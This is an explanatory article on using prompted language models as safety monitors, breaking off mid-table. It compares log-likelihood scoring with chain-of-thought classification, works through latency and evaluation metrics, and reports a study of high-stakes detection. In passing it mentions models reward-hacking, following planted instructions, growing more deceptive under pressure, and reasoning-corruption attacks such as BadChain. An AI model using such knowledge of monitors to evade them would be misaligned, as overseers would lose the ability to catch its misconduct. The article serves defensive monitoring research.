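# Chain-of-thought and log-likelihood prompting as baselines for real-time monitoring of language models

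## Two ways to prompt a language model to act as a monitor

In AI safety, a monitor is a system that reads a language model's inputs or outputs and flags those that may be harmful. The monitor is often a language model itself. Developers give it an instruction describing what to look for, paste in the conversation and read off an answer. Martin and Roger (2026) point out in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* that this spares developers from creating specialized training data. There are two established ways to get the answer. In chain-of-thought classification, the model writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. In log-likelihood scoring, the model writes nothing, and a program compares the probabilities the model assigns to two fixed answers. Both methods serve as baselines for newer monitors that use less compute, and McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues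 (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared them on the same conversations.

One message in the training data of McKenzie and colleagues begins "I can't believe the negligence at this construction site!" The writer adds that everyone there is in danger and that something has to change. The monitor must decide whether the message is high-stakes, meaning that what a language model says or does in response could have serious real-world consequences. An angry tone is not enough to decide this, because another message in the same data is at least as heated but is about where to have dinner on Friday.

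### Scoring two fixed answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Log-likelihood scoring uses these probabilities directly, without picking a token.

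An answer may take several tokens. Its probability is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones already in place. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and that sum is the log-likelihood of answer y after prompt x:

log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes how to compute the log-likelihood of an answer. The program appends the answer to the prompt and runs the model once on the whole sequence. This single pass produces predictions for every position, so the program only has to look up the log-probability of each answer token and add these up.

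For the construction-site message, one prompt from McKenzie and colleagues asks for an assessment that starts "The given conversation is" and continues with "high-stakes" or "low-stakes". Suppose the model splits "high-stakes" into three tokens with log-probabilities of −1.10, −0.06 and −0.04. The log-likelihood of that answer, l_high, is −1.2. Suppose the same sum for "low-stakes", l_low, comes to −2.3. The score is

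p = exp(l_high) / (exp(l_high) + exp(l_low))

Here exp(−1.2) is about 0.30 and exp(−2.3) is about 0.10, so the monitor's high-stakes score for the message is p = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

The two answers together have a probability of only 0.40. The formula ignores the other 0.60, which covers everything else the model might have written, including a refusal to discuss the matter. McKenzie and colleagues chose the method partly for this reason, since refusals were common on their test conversations and a model cannot refuse if it does not generate any text. However, the score depends only on the difference between the two log-likelihoods. Values of −11.2 and −12.3 would also give 0.75, although both answers would then be extremely improbable. This is one of several reasons not to treat the score as a literal probability.

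Answer length can also distort the comparison. Log-probabilities are never above zero, so extra tokens can only lower the sum, and a long answer tends to score lower than a short one. This hardly matters for "high-stakes" and "low-stakes", which are close in length. When the answers differ more in length, evaluators can divide each sum by the number of tokens, as *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) does for mathematics questions. They can also score a label instead of the full answer. *PalmX 2025* (2025), a test of knowledge of Arabic and Islamic culture, compares only the letters of the options.

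The simplest version uses single-token answers. Martin and Roger tell the model to respond "1" if a transcript meets the criteria and "0" if it does not, and compute P(1) / (P(0) + P(1)). If the construction-site message yields P(1) = 0.60 and P(0) = 0.20, the score is again 0.75. Both probabilities come from the same next-token distribution, so they require only one pass through the model. Several tokens can express the same verdict, such as "Yes" and "yes", so Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, add up the probabilities of all tokens that mean YES, do the same for NO, and normalise the two totals.

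Log-likelihood prompting requires access to the model's token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has them, but many commercial interfaces do not expose them, as Biderman and colleagues complain. A developer who uses such an interface has to rely on the text the model generates.

### Reasoning first, verdict second

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that large models did better on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems when the prompt contained a few worked examples with the intermediate steps written out. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), later work elicited the same behaviour without examples, using only a plain instruction such as "Let's think step by step".

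A chain-of-thought classifier applies this to monitoring. McKenzie and colleagues instruct the model to reason inside scratchpad tags before it classifies. A prompt in that style might read: "Decide whether the conversation below is high-stakes or low-stakes. Reason between the scratchpad tags. Then finish with one line, either VERDICT: high or VERDICT: low." For the construction-site message, the model might write that the sender reports negligence on a building site, that accidents there can kill, and that the sender may act on whatever advice they receive, then finish with "VERDICT: high".

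A small program, the parser, searches the output for that line and turns it into a label. It ignores the reasoning, which has already influenced the verdict. If the model stops before the last line, or writes "VERDICT: it depends", the output is invalid, and the developer needs a rule for what to do with the message. Log-likelihood scoring avoids this problem because its two possible answers are fixed before the model runs.

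Labels of "high" or "low" are not enough to rank messages by risk. The usual remedy is to ask for a number. Martin and Roger have the model end its reasoning with a score from 0 to 100, and their prompt defines a score below 25 as a clean transcript and one above 75 as clear evidence of misbehaviour. Another remedy is to run the classifier several times with some randomness in the choice of tokens, so that the reasoning differs each time. If four runs out of five end in "high", the score is 0.8. Numerical scores can also be averaged, so 85, 70, 90, 80 and 75 give 80. Five runs generate five times as much text as one.

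Martin and Roger do not combine the two methods by letting the model reason and then reading the probability of "high" at the verdict line, because they argue that after reasoning the probability no longer reflects confidence. Once the model has reasoned in its scratchpad that the building site is dangerous, it is nearly certain to write "high", however close the case was at the start. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the effect on models that grade other models' answers. When GPT-4o graded answers one at a time on one of their benchmarks, the standard deviation of its score distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it.

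### The plain generated verdict

A developer can also tell the model to answer "high" or "low" immediately and use that word as the verdict. This approach is easy to confuse with the other two. Like chain-of-thought prompting, it uses generated text, but the model writes no reasoning. It may use the same prompt as log-likelihood scoring, but the developer keeps only the generated word and discards the probabilities.

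The construction-site message illustrates the difference. With the numbers above, the first token of "high-stakes" has a probability of about 0.33. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.45, a program that always picks the most probable token will produce a refusal instead of a verdict, while log-likelihood scoring will return 0.75 from the same model and prompt.

Even when the model answers properly, a yes or no conveys less than the probability behind it. Gulati and Wunder call the sampled verdict a "one-bit degradation" of the probability score, because messages at 0.55 and 0.99 would normally both come out as "yes", and nobody can tell which to look at first. Asking for a written number can still leave many ties. Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, grade pairs of responses from 1 to 9 without reasoning. When they took the most probable grade for each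 response, 35% of the pairs tied. Averaging the grades, weighted by their probabilities, can separate such pairs. A result for "prompting without reasoning" may therefore come from either the written answer or the underlying probabilities, so it is worth checking which one the experimenters recorded.

### Chain-of-thought monitoring is something else

The similar term "chain-of-thought monitoring" refers to what the monitor reads. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer a user or take an action, and a chain-of-thought monitor checks that reasoning for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) reports that models which exploit flaws in their training rewards, or follow instructions planted in a document, often write explicitly in their reasoning that they are doing so. The approach works only if the incriminating reasoning appears in a form that the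 monitor can read, as *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) sets out. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that the monitor must also be able to detect dangerous behaviour from that reasoning.

A chain-of-thought classifier, by contrast, writes out its own reasoning and can judge any text, including the construction-site message, which contains no model reasoning. A monitor can also judge another model's reasoning without writing out any of its own. In one test by Martin and Roger, the monitor reads a model's reasoning about a biology question and has to detect whether that model is covertly working on a mathematics problem. Their one-token prompt asks for "1" or "0", so this is chain-of-thought monitoring by log-likelihood scoring.

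### When the verdict has to arrive

An operator can block a reply before it appears, check it while it streams to the user, or review the conversation afterwards. Monitoring counts as real time here if the verdict can still change what the user sees, which is true of the first two but not of later review, however fast the monitor runs. Later review can still lead to a suspended account or a repaired safeguard.

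An operator can decide whether to block based on the user's message alone. The monitor scores the construction-site complaint, and the operator delays or hides the assistant's answer until the score is ready. If the operator also wants to check the answer, the assistant must finish generating it first. The user then either waits for both generation and checking, or reads the text before the verdict arrives. *Kelp* (2025) describes both problems, and *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to checks at the end of each chunk if the operator releases the chunk before checking it.

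Streaming checks examine an answer in parts as the model writes it. *FreoStream* (2026) defines the finest version, in which a guardrail judges each new token safe or unsafe and the system continues or stops. The guardrail cannot see later tokens, so it tends to block harmless text on sensitive subjects and to miss some attacks. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each sentence instead. A buffer holds a sentence back until a monitor has checked it, while the main model writes the next one, so the user reads about one sentence behind. The trained monitor caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences, with a false-positive rate of 7.41%.

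A monitor can check an answer after every token, after every sentence, or once at the end. For a 200-token answer with ten sentences, that means 200 calls, ten calls, or one call. A monitor that takes several seconds per verdict may be acceptable for one call but far too slow for 200.

### How to measure a monitor

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the most common measure. It is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. Suppose three high-stakes messages score 0.90, 0.75 and 0.40, and three low-stakes ones score 0.60, 0.40 and 0.10, which makes nine pairs. The messages at 0.90 and 0.75 each score above all three low-stakes messages, which gives 6 points. The high-stakes message at 0.40 is below 0.60, tied with 0.40 and above 0.10, which adds 1.5. The total is 7.5 out of 9, an AUROC of 0.83.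 Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but an operator uses only one, usually a strict one. The true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate measures performance at that threshold. Suppose a monitor scores 10,000 harmless conversations and 20 harmful ones, and the threshold is set so that it flags 1% of the harmless ones, which is 100. If it also flags 10 of the harmful ones, its true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate is 50%, but only 10 of its 110 flags are correct. How many false flags are acceptable depends on what a flag triggers. A 20% false-positive rate would be unacceptable if each flag blocked a user, but might be fine if a flag only sent the conversation to a second check.

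Monitors with similar AUROC can differ considerably at strict thresholds. Gulati and Wunder compared two scores for spotting wrong answers to school mathematics problems. For one model, their test did not establish a difference in AUROC, but when a reviewer could check only 5% of the answers, one score caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. For strong classifiers, Martin and Roger use a compromise called logAUC, the area under the curve for false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

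Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among 100 messages that a well-calibrated monitor scores at 0.75, about 75 are high-stakes. A monitor can rank messages well without being well calibrated. For example, halving all of a calibrated monitor's scores preserves their order, so AUROC stays the same, but about 75% of the messages now scored at 0.375 are high-stakes. Poor calibration is a problem for an operator who blocks every message above 0.5 or averages the scores of two monitors, but not for one who only reviews the riskiest 5%.

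### Activation probes and the purpose of a baseline

McKenzie and colleagues compared the prompted monitors with an activation probe, a small classifier that needs less computation and is trained on the internal activations of the monitored model. As a model processes a message, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers. In Llama-3.3-70B, the open model they monitored, each list has 8,192 entries. One simple probe averages these lists over the message, multiplies each entry of the average by a learned weight, adds up the results and maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. For example, with two entries instead of 8,192, an average of (2, −1) and weights of (0.8, 0.5) give 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, which the function 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) maps to 0.75. The probe adds almost no work because the model already computes the activations to answer the user. But unlike a prompted monitor, it needs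 labelled examples for training.

A probe can also be the first stage of a cascade, a monitor in which a stage that uses little compute selects the cases for a stage that uses more. For instance, the probe might score every message, and a prompted model might evaluate only the tenth with the most uncertain scores.

A probe's AUROC of 0.90 is hard to judge on its own, because the test conversations may be so easy that any method would reach it. Researchers therefore run an established method, called a baseline, on the same data. If a prompted model reaches 0.80, the probe is the better detector, but if the prompted model reaches 0.97, the probe's only advantage is that it uses less compute. The comparison is fair only if the baseline is carefully designed, because a poor prompt makes any competing method look good. For log-likelihood scoring, McKenzie and colleagues wrote four prompts, tried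 all of them with each model on separate development data, and picked one per model for the final test.

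## Why written reasoning costs time: calculation and measurement

Log-likelihood scoring needs one or two passes through the monitor to classify the construction-site message. A chain-of-thought classifier might write 200 tokens of reasoning about the same message before it gives its answer. Generating those tokens adds only modestly to the arithmetic needed to read the prompt, but it takes up nearly all of the waiting time.

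### Reading in parallel, writing in sequence

A language model first processes the prompt, a phase called prefill. To predict what follows token 300, it needs tokens 1 to 300, which are all available from the start, so it can process every position at the same time. During prefill it also stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache. *All About Transformer Inference* explains that the model reuses these results for later tokens instead of processing the earlier text again.

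During decoding, the phase in which the model writes, each new token depends on the ones before it, so 200 tokens require about 200 passes through the whole model, one after another.

Pope, Douglas and colleagues at Google gave an early analysis of the two phases in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022). They estimate that a model with N parameters, the numbers it learned in training, performs about 2N operations for each token it reads or writes, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The estimate omits the arithmetic for attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to each other, which is usually a small share of the total in large models.

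A monitor with 8 billion parameters performs 16 billion operations per token. Reading a prompt of 500 tokens takes about 8 trillion operations, and writing 200 tokens of reasoning takes another 3.2 trillion. If delay were proportional to the operation count, a verdict with reasoning would take 1.4 times as long as one without.

Pope and colleagues ran PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, on 64 of Google's own chips. With 1,920 tokens of earlier conversation already in the cache, the system read 64 new tokens and wrote 64 in a total of 1.9 seconds. At the reported 29 milliseconds per generated token, writing took about 1.86 seconds of that, and reading took only a few hundredths of a second.

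### Why memory sets the pace

Before a chip can use a model's parameters, it has to move them from its main memory to its arithmetic units, and it does so again on every pass. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a model on a single chip with short texts:

time per pass = max(p × N / B, 2 × N × b / C)

Here p is the number of bytes per parameter, B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second and C is the number of operations the chip can perform per second. Erdil uses b for the number of requests the chip handles together, each of which adds one token per pass. The formula also gives a rough time for prefill if b is the number of prompt tokens. The first term is the time to move the parameters and the second is the time for the arithmetic. The two can overlap, so the longer one determines the total.

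*Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel, 2026) lists the manufacturer's figures for the A100, a common Nvidia data-centre chip, as 312 trillion operations and 1.6 trillion bytes per second. At two bytes per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter monitor occupies 16 billion bytes, which take 10 milliseconds to read from memory. The arithmetic for a single token takes 0.05 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time during decoding. In prefill, reading the parameters still takes 10 milliseconds, but the arithmetic for 500 tokens takes 26, so arithmetic limits the speed.

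By this calculation, the monitor reads its prompt in 26 milliseconds and then takes 2.0 seconds to write its reasoning. The reasoning requires 40% more operations but makes the monitor take nearly 80 times as long.

Measurements confirm the explanation. *SLIM* (2026) found that Mistral-7B used close to 80% of a GPU's memory bandwidth on average while decoding, with frequent peaks near 100%. In a worked example in *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), decoding for 64 requests at once used 80% of a chip's memory bandwidth but only 12% of its arithmetic capacity.

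### What batching changes

A server can batch many requests into one pass, moving the parameters once for all of them. By Erdil's formula, the A100 could add one token to each of 195 requests in the same 10 milliseconds it needs for a single request. Batching therefore greatly reduces the server time per token, but a single verdict still takes 200 sequential passes.

In practice, each request becomes slower as the batch grows, because every request has its own key-value cache and the chip has to read all of them on each pass. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), this is why memory bandwidth limits the attention part of decoding at any batch size. Usami and colleagues measured 11.9 to 13.6 milliseconds per output token when Llama2-7B handled one request on an A100. With 32 requests, each output token took 14.9 milliseconds for short texts and 57.9 for the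 longest, which had 1,600 tokens each of input and output.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that a large gain in throughput can bring a much smaller reduction in delay. The experiment ran Qwen3-8B on 256 school mathematics problems with one H100, a newer Nvidia chip. Hugging Face's standard generation code produced 24.1 tokens per second when it handled one problem at a time. In batches of 32 it produced 653.5, or 20.4 per problem, so each answer took slightly longer. With vLLM, a program built for serving many requests, the total reached 13,392.5 tokens per second, 556 times the first figure. If all 256 problems ran together and each used its full allowance of 256 tokens, the whole set took about 4.9 seconds. The standard code, handling one problem at a time, would have taken 10.6 seconds to produce a single answer of that length, only about twice as long.

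### How long 200 tokens take

*Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single one-token pass through an 8-billion-parameter model took 41.12 milliseconds. At that rate, 200 tokens of reasoning take 8.2 seconds. An optimised server would probably be faster, because most of the 41 milliseconds seems to have been software overhead. The paper does not specify the software used, but Hugging Face's code also needed 41 milliseconds per token in the Qwen3-8B experiment, on a newer chip. The paper's timings for smaller models also suggest overhead. A pass took 31.52 milliseconds with 1.5 billion parameters and 39.16 with 7 billion, whereas the smaller model would have needed only about a fifth of the time if moving the parameters had been the main constraint.

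Current serving software is three to four times faster. At the per-token times Usami and colleagues report for vLLM 0.12, generating 200 tokens takes 2.4 to 2.7 seconds. Prefill took 17 milliseconds for 100 tokens and 104 milliseconds for 1,600, which suggests about 40 milliseconds for a 500-token prompt. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) reports that Apertus-8B, an open model in live service, takes about 11 milliseconds between tokens, or about 2.2 seconds for 200 tokens.

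Specialised hardware can decode faster still. Usami and colleagues also tested GroqRack, a system of 72 cards that keeps the whole model in fast on-chip memory, and it wrote a token every 3 milliseconds. But the version they tested also read the prompt one token at a time, which took 252 milliseconds for 100 tokens and over 4 seconds for 1,600. Erdil cites a top speed in 2024 of about 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B among commercial services that did not use Groq's chips.

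| Source of the timing | Model and system | Reading 500 tokens | Writing 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's formula | 8B model, A100 | 0.03 s | 2.0 s |
| Usami and colleagues | Llama2-7B, A100 with vLLM | about 0.04 s | 2.4–2.7 s |
| Usami and colleagues | Llama2-7B, GroqRack | about 1.3 s | 0.6 s |
| *Beyond Pre-Training* | Apertus-8B, live service | – | 2.2 s |
| Xie and colleagues | 8B model, software not stated | – | 8.2 s |
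| *Inference for Reasoning Models* | Qwen3-8B, H100, one request at a time | – | 8.3 s |
| Commercial service cited by Erdil | Llama 3 8B, 2024 | – | 0.5 s |

The times in the last two columns are calculated from each source's per-token or per-prompt figures. On the A100 with vLLM, a verdict after 200 tokens of reasoning takes about 60 times as long as reading the prompt alone. The ratio of operation counts is 1.4, which greatly understates the delay.

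The ratio shrinks when the monitor reads long texts. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, had a 7-billion-parameter model write 128 tokens after prompts of different lengths. Decoding took more time than prefill until the prompt reached about 2,000 tokens. The single-request times of Usami and colleagues imply a much later crossover, since reading 1,600 tokens on their A100 took no longer than writing nine. The difference is probably due to batching, which Wang, Xiao and colleagues used. Requests in a batch share decoding passes, but the model still has to read every prompt. A busy server that monitors long transcripts may therefore spend much of its time reading, whichever method it uses.

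### Scoring two answers

A program can score "high-stakes" and "low-stakes" after the same 500-token prompt by processing the prompt once, keeping the key-value cache and running only the two answers from there. With three tokens each, the answers add 96 billion operations, or 1.2% of the roughly 8 trillion needed for the prompt. Running the full prompt separately for each answer would take about 16 trillion.

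Scoring an answer of a few tokens adds little time. *LAPS* (2026), which proposes a serving system, models the time needed to process a few new tokens after a cached text. Up to a certain number of new tokens, memory traffic determines the time, so six tokens take about as long as one. On the A100, a second pass to score the answer would add roughly 10 milliseconds to the 40 for the prompt, though single-token answers don't need one.

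Generating a verdict without written reasoning takes longer than reading the first token's probabilities, but less time than writing out the reasoning first. *Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard Multilingual 8B V1 NIM Performance* gives NVIDIA's timings for an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier on an A100. For one request, apparently with 500 tokens of input and about 10 of output, the first token arrived after 48.3 milliseconds and the average response took 136 milliseconds. A program that needs only the first token's probabilities could stop after 48.3 milliseconds.

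A single pass can also be slow on a busy server. In the same figures, the first token took 2.05 seconds and the full response 3.56 seconds with 100 simultaneous requests. Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy, so requests queue for them. An operator who wants fast scores needs enough hardware for peak traffic.

Hosted models add further delays. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared prompted models such as GPT-4o with small fine-tuned classifiers that output a score for each class directly. Latency and cost were one to two orders of magnitude lower for the classifiers, even though the prompted models only had to write a label. The models also differed in size and hosting, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of generating text.

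### Repeated checks, samples and retries

One verdict takes 2.4 seconds, and a monitoring system may need many. Suppose the monitored model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning in 20 steps, and a monitor checks each step by writing 200 tokens of its own. The monitor writes 4,000 tokens in total, four times as many as the model it monitors. At 12 milliseconds per token, the model finishes in 12 seconds, while the 20 checks would take 48 seconds if they ran one after another.

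Repeated reading adds to this. If each check includes the full history and starts with 500 tokens of instructions and context, the 20 checks read 20,500 tokens in total. With a cache, the monitor processes only 1,500. Wang, Xiao and colleagues found that prefill time grows in proportion to the number of tokens not yet in the cache, so it should fall by a similar proportion. The same applies when the operator checks a conversation at every new message, provided the prompt puts the instructions first and adds new text at the end.

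Repeated sampling does not necessarily multiply the delay, because the samples can run as a batch. Five runs of 200 tokens would take 12 seconds in sequence. In a batch, they share one prompt and each transfer of the model's parameters from memory, and the timings of Usami and colleagues suggest that they would take less than 3 seconds. The operator still has to wait for the longest run and pay for all 1,000 tokens.

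Retries cannot run as a batch, because the program cannot detect an invalid output until the model has stopped writing. If 20% of outputs are invalid and each attempt is independent, one message in five needs a second attempt and one in 25 needs a third. Retries then raise the average time by only a quarter, but messages that need a third attempt take more than 7 seconds. The wait will often be longer, since an output that never reaches a verdict may run to the token limit, and one such attempt takes 12 seconds at a limit of 1,000 tokens. Log-likelihood scoring does not need retries for invalid outputs.

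### A monitor that runs alongside the model

A monitor can also work while the monitored model is still writing. *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks another model's reasoning for nine kinds of error, including calculation mistakes, loops and drift away from the question. After each step, which the system detects by a blank line, a prompted monitor receives the problem and all the steps so far. It writes a yes-or-no flag, the type of error, a confidence value, a quotation of the faulty passage and an explanation. If the flag is positive, the system stops the model. Because the explanation comes after the flag, the required output is closer to a plain generated verdict than to chain-of-thought classification. A monitor that had to reason before giving the flag would take longer.

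Wang, Zhou and colleagues measured the delay during attacks meant to corrupt the model's reasoning. Under BadChain, which uses planted examples to steer the model towards a wrong answer, the total time with the monitor was 1.04 times the time without it. Under another attack, which puts a false answer in the prompt, the ratio was 0.66 because the monitor stopped the model early. The monitor saved the most time under Deadlock, which traps the model in endless repetition. The model ran for over 428 seconds without the monitor and less than 4 with it.

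These results support using such a monitor against runaway reasoning. They do not show that monitoring adds little delay to ordinary requests, because all the timings come from attacks, and most of the savings come from stopping the model. When the reasoning is sound, the monitor has to check every step and saves no time by stopping the model. The timings also don't measure the monitor's accuracy. GPT-4o, the monitor used in the attack tests, located the first error in 68.67% of test cases, compared with 87.11% for Gemini-3-Flash.

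In one attack, the trapped model never produced a blank line, so the monitor received the entire loop as a single step. The monitor detected the problem but ran out of tokens trying to quote the whole passage. This increased the total time from 41.92 to 50.06 seconds. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that checking after a fixed number of tokens might prevent this failure. They also acknowledge that using a large model as a monitor takes considerable computing power, even when it adds little delay.

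Wang, Zhou and colleagues argue that running the monitor in parallel with the model limits the added delay to the time for a single step. This holds only if the monitor can check a step as quickly as the model completes one. In the 20-step example, the model completes a step every 0.6 seconds, while a check with 200 tokens of reasoning takes 2.4 seconds. The monitor has to run at least four checks at once to avoid a growing backlog, and each verdict still arrives four steps late.

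### Blocking a reply before it appears

Faster hardware, shorter reasoning and parallel execution can each reduce the delay. Whether this is enough depends on how soon the operator needs the verdict.

The limits are tightest when the user sees nothing until the monitor has finished. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) puts the usual target for the first token of a reply at 500 milliseconds to 2 seconds in chat and less than 200 milliseconds in coding and voice applications. The A100 with vLLM misses all of these targets if the monitor writes 200 tokens of reasoning. The commercial service, at 400 tokens per second, would need 0.5 seconds for the same reasoning, which is acceptable for chat but not for voice.

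More chips speed up generation only up to a point, because they have to exchange results within every layer of the model. Under Erdil's simplified assumptions about these exchanges, an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers is fastest on about 18 A100s, at roughly 1.4 milliseconds per token. The 200 tokens then take 0.28 seconds. Adding more chips would make it slower, and few operators would dedicate even 18 to such a small monitor.

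Newer chips will not close the gap between the two methods either, if past trends continue. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites estimates that peak arithmetic speed grows 3.0-fold every two years and memory bandwidth 1.6-fold. Decoding depends on bandwidth, so reading would speed up more than writing. Speculative decoding helps somewhat by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model checks in a single pass. But *FairBatching* (2025) notes that decoding is still sequential.

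Short reasoning is more promising here, since forty tokens take about half a second on the A100. Keeping it short is difficult, however, especially with small models. Xie and colleagues gave school mathematics problems to models trained to reason at length, always choosing the most probable token. The 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 1,904 tokens on average and the 7-billion-parameter model 758, largely because the smaller one more often fell into repetition. At their measured speeds, the smaller model would take about 60 seconds per problem and the larger one about 30. A monitoring prompt may well produce shorter reasoning, but a smaller monitor will not necessarily reach a verdict faster. A strict token limit caps the delay but may cut off the output before the verdict.

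Running the monitor in parallel with the assistant works well if the operator checks only the user's message, because both can start at once. If the assistant reasons for 5 seconds before it answers, a monitor that takes 2.4 seconds adds no delay. If the assistant answers immediately, the user waits 2.4 seconds for text that could have started after a small fraction of a second. If the operator also checks the complete answer, the monitor's reasoning time is added to the time the assistant takes to write it.

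### Checking a reply as it streams

During streaming, the monitor has to keep pace with the assistant. An assistant that writes a token every 12 milliseconds finishes a 200-token answer of ten sentences in 2.4 seconds, averaging one sentence every 0.24 seconds. A monitor of the same speed that reasons for 200 tokens delivers its verdict on the first sentence after 2.6 seconds, when the answer is already complete. If the earlier text is cached, log-likelihood scoring needs one short pass per sentence, which takes about as long as generating one token.

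Faster hardware does not change this if the assistant runs on it too, because the monitor still writes ten times as many tokens as the sentence contains. The monitor lags less when it runs faster than the assistant. Erdil's figures for 2024 put Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second. An assistant at that speed writes a sentence in 0.13 seconds, while the 8-billion-parameter monitor, at 400 tokens per second, takes 0.5 seconds to check it. The assistant writes almost four more sentences in that time. To keep up without running checks in parallel, the monitor would have to limit its reasoning to about 50 tokens.

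The operator can replace the repeated delays with one pause at the start by overlapping enough checks. The first sentence appears after 2.6 seconds, and the rest follows at 50 milliseconds per token, which is within the usual targets for chat. The verdict on each later sentence is ready by the time the user has seen the one before it. But this requires up to ten checks at once for a single user, and the opening pause is as long as it would be if the operator had blocked the reply.

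### Reviewing conversations afterwards

When conversations are reviewed later, a delay of 2 or even 8 seconds is irrelevant. The limit is how many conversations the hardware can process, and batching and running requests in parallel solve that problem. One H100 could generate 200 tokens of reasoning about each of a million conversations in a little over four hours at the 13,392.5 tokens per second that Qwen3-8B reached with vLLM. That test used short mathematics problems, so longer transcripts would take more time.

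The operation count is also a better guide to cost in this case, because large batches use more of the arithmetic capacity. Shorter reasoning still saves money and electricity. Wang, Xiao and colleagues found that total energy use rises in proportion to output length. An operator who cannot afford reasoning for every conversation can reserve it for the later stage of a cascade.

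## A direct comparison on high-stakes conversations

Written reasoning can add seconds to every verdict, so it is worthwhile only if it improves the verdicts. McKenzie and colleagues tried both methods with six open models. Log-likelihood scoring was much more accurate with the two smallest models. Of the four larger models, two did better with log-likelihood scoring and two with reasoning. However, two of the log-likelihood results conflict with figures elsewhere in the paper, and if those other figures are correct, reasoning compares considerably better.

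### What "high-stakes" means

A conversation is high-stakes if a bad answer could cause real damage, even if nobody is doing anything wrong. Asking a chatbot for medical or investment advice is an example. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues argue for monitoring such conversations because mistakes in them have larger consequences, and because high stakes often come with pressure, which can make language models more deceptive.

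Their own test of the link between stakes and deception had mixed results. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the stakes of examples from five datasets on deception by Llama-3.3-70B. Deception increased with the stakes in two datasets and had no clear relationship with them in two others. It decreased in the fifth, where a model can hide a possible rule violation from an auditor. An operator can therefore use a high-stakes flag to find where a mistake would matter, but the flag is poor evidence that a model is lying.

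### The test conversations

McKenzie and colleagues built six test sets from existing datasets. The sets differ widely in subject, size and length.

| Test set | Content | Conversations | Average length in tokens | Annotators agree with each other | Annotators agree with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Chats with an assistant, including harmful requests | 2,984 | 276 | 80% | 89% |
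| Aya Redteaming | Prompts in several languages, written to elicit harmful replies | 1,513 | 23 | 58% | 75% |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations in which a model uses tools | 734 | 804 | 79% | 87% |
| MT Samples | Transcribed medical reports | 604 | 785 | 85% | 93% |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 170 | 85% | 92% |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 328 | 78% | 84% |

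GPT-4o also supplied the labels. McKenzie and colleagues prompted it to judge whether each situation was high-stakes and to give, in order, a reason, a stakes score and a confidence score, with both scores from 1 to 10. They labelled stakes scores of 1 to 3 as low-stakes and 8 to 10 as high-stakes. They discarded examples with stakes scores in between or with low confidence, then balanced each set so that half of it was high-stakes. The paper gives the confidence cutoff as 8 in most places but as 6 in its description of the test sets.

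The construction-site message would have stayed in the test if GPT-4o had given it a 9 with high confidence, but would have been removed if it had received a 6. A monitor in real use would still have to judge that message. Removing borderline cases makes the test easier, so the AUROC values are probably higher than the same monitors would reach on ordinary traffic.

To check the labels, the paper's main contributors rated 20 examples from each dataset, with two people rating each example. They agreed with GPT-4o on 86.7% of high-or-low judgements but with each other on only 77.6%, so GPT-4o's labels seem at least reasonable for the concept. Agreement was lowest on Aya Redteaming, where many prompts require cultural knowledge, such as a request for a funny story about sati, the historical practice of burning a widow on her husband's funeral pyre. These percentages are rough because the sample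 from each dataset was small.

Some other judgements also depend on context. In ToolACE, a request for a stock price can count as high-stakes because the model provides real-time trading information for a financial company. Neither GPT-4o's instructions nor the monitors' log-likelihood prompts define "high-stakes", so AUROC here measures how closely a monitor's scores match GPT-4o's interpretation of the term.

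### Four prompts for scoring and one for reasoning

The four prompt templates that McKenzie and colleagues wrote for log-likelihood scoring differ in the answers they compare and in where the instructions appear.

| Template | Answers compared | Position of the instructions | Models tested with it |
|---|---|---|---|
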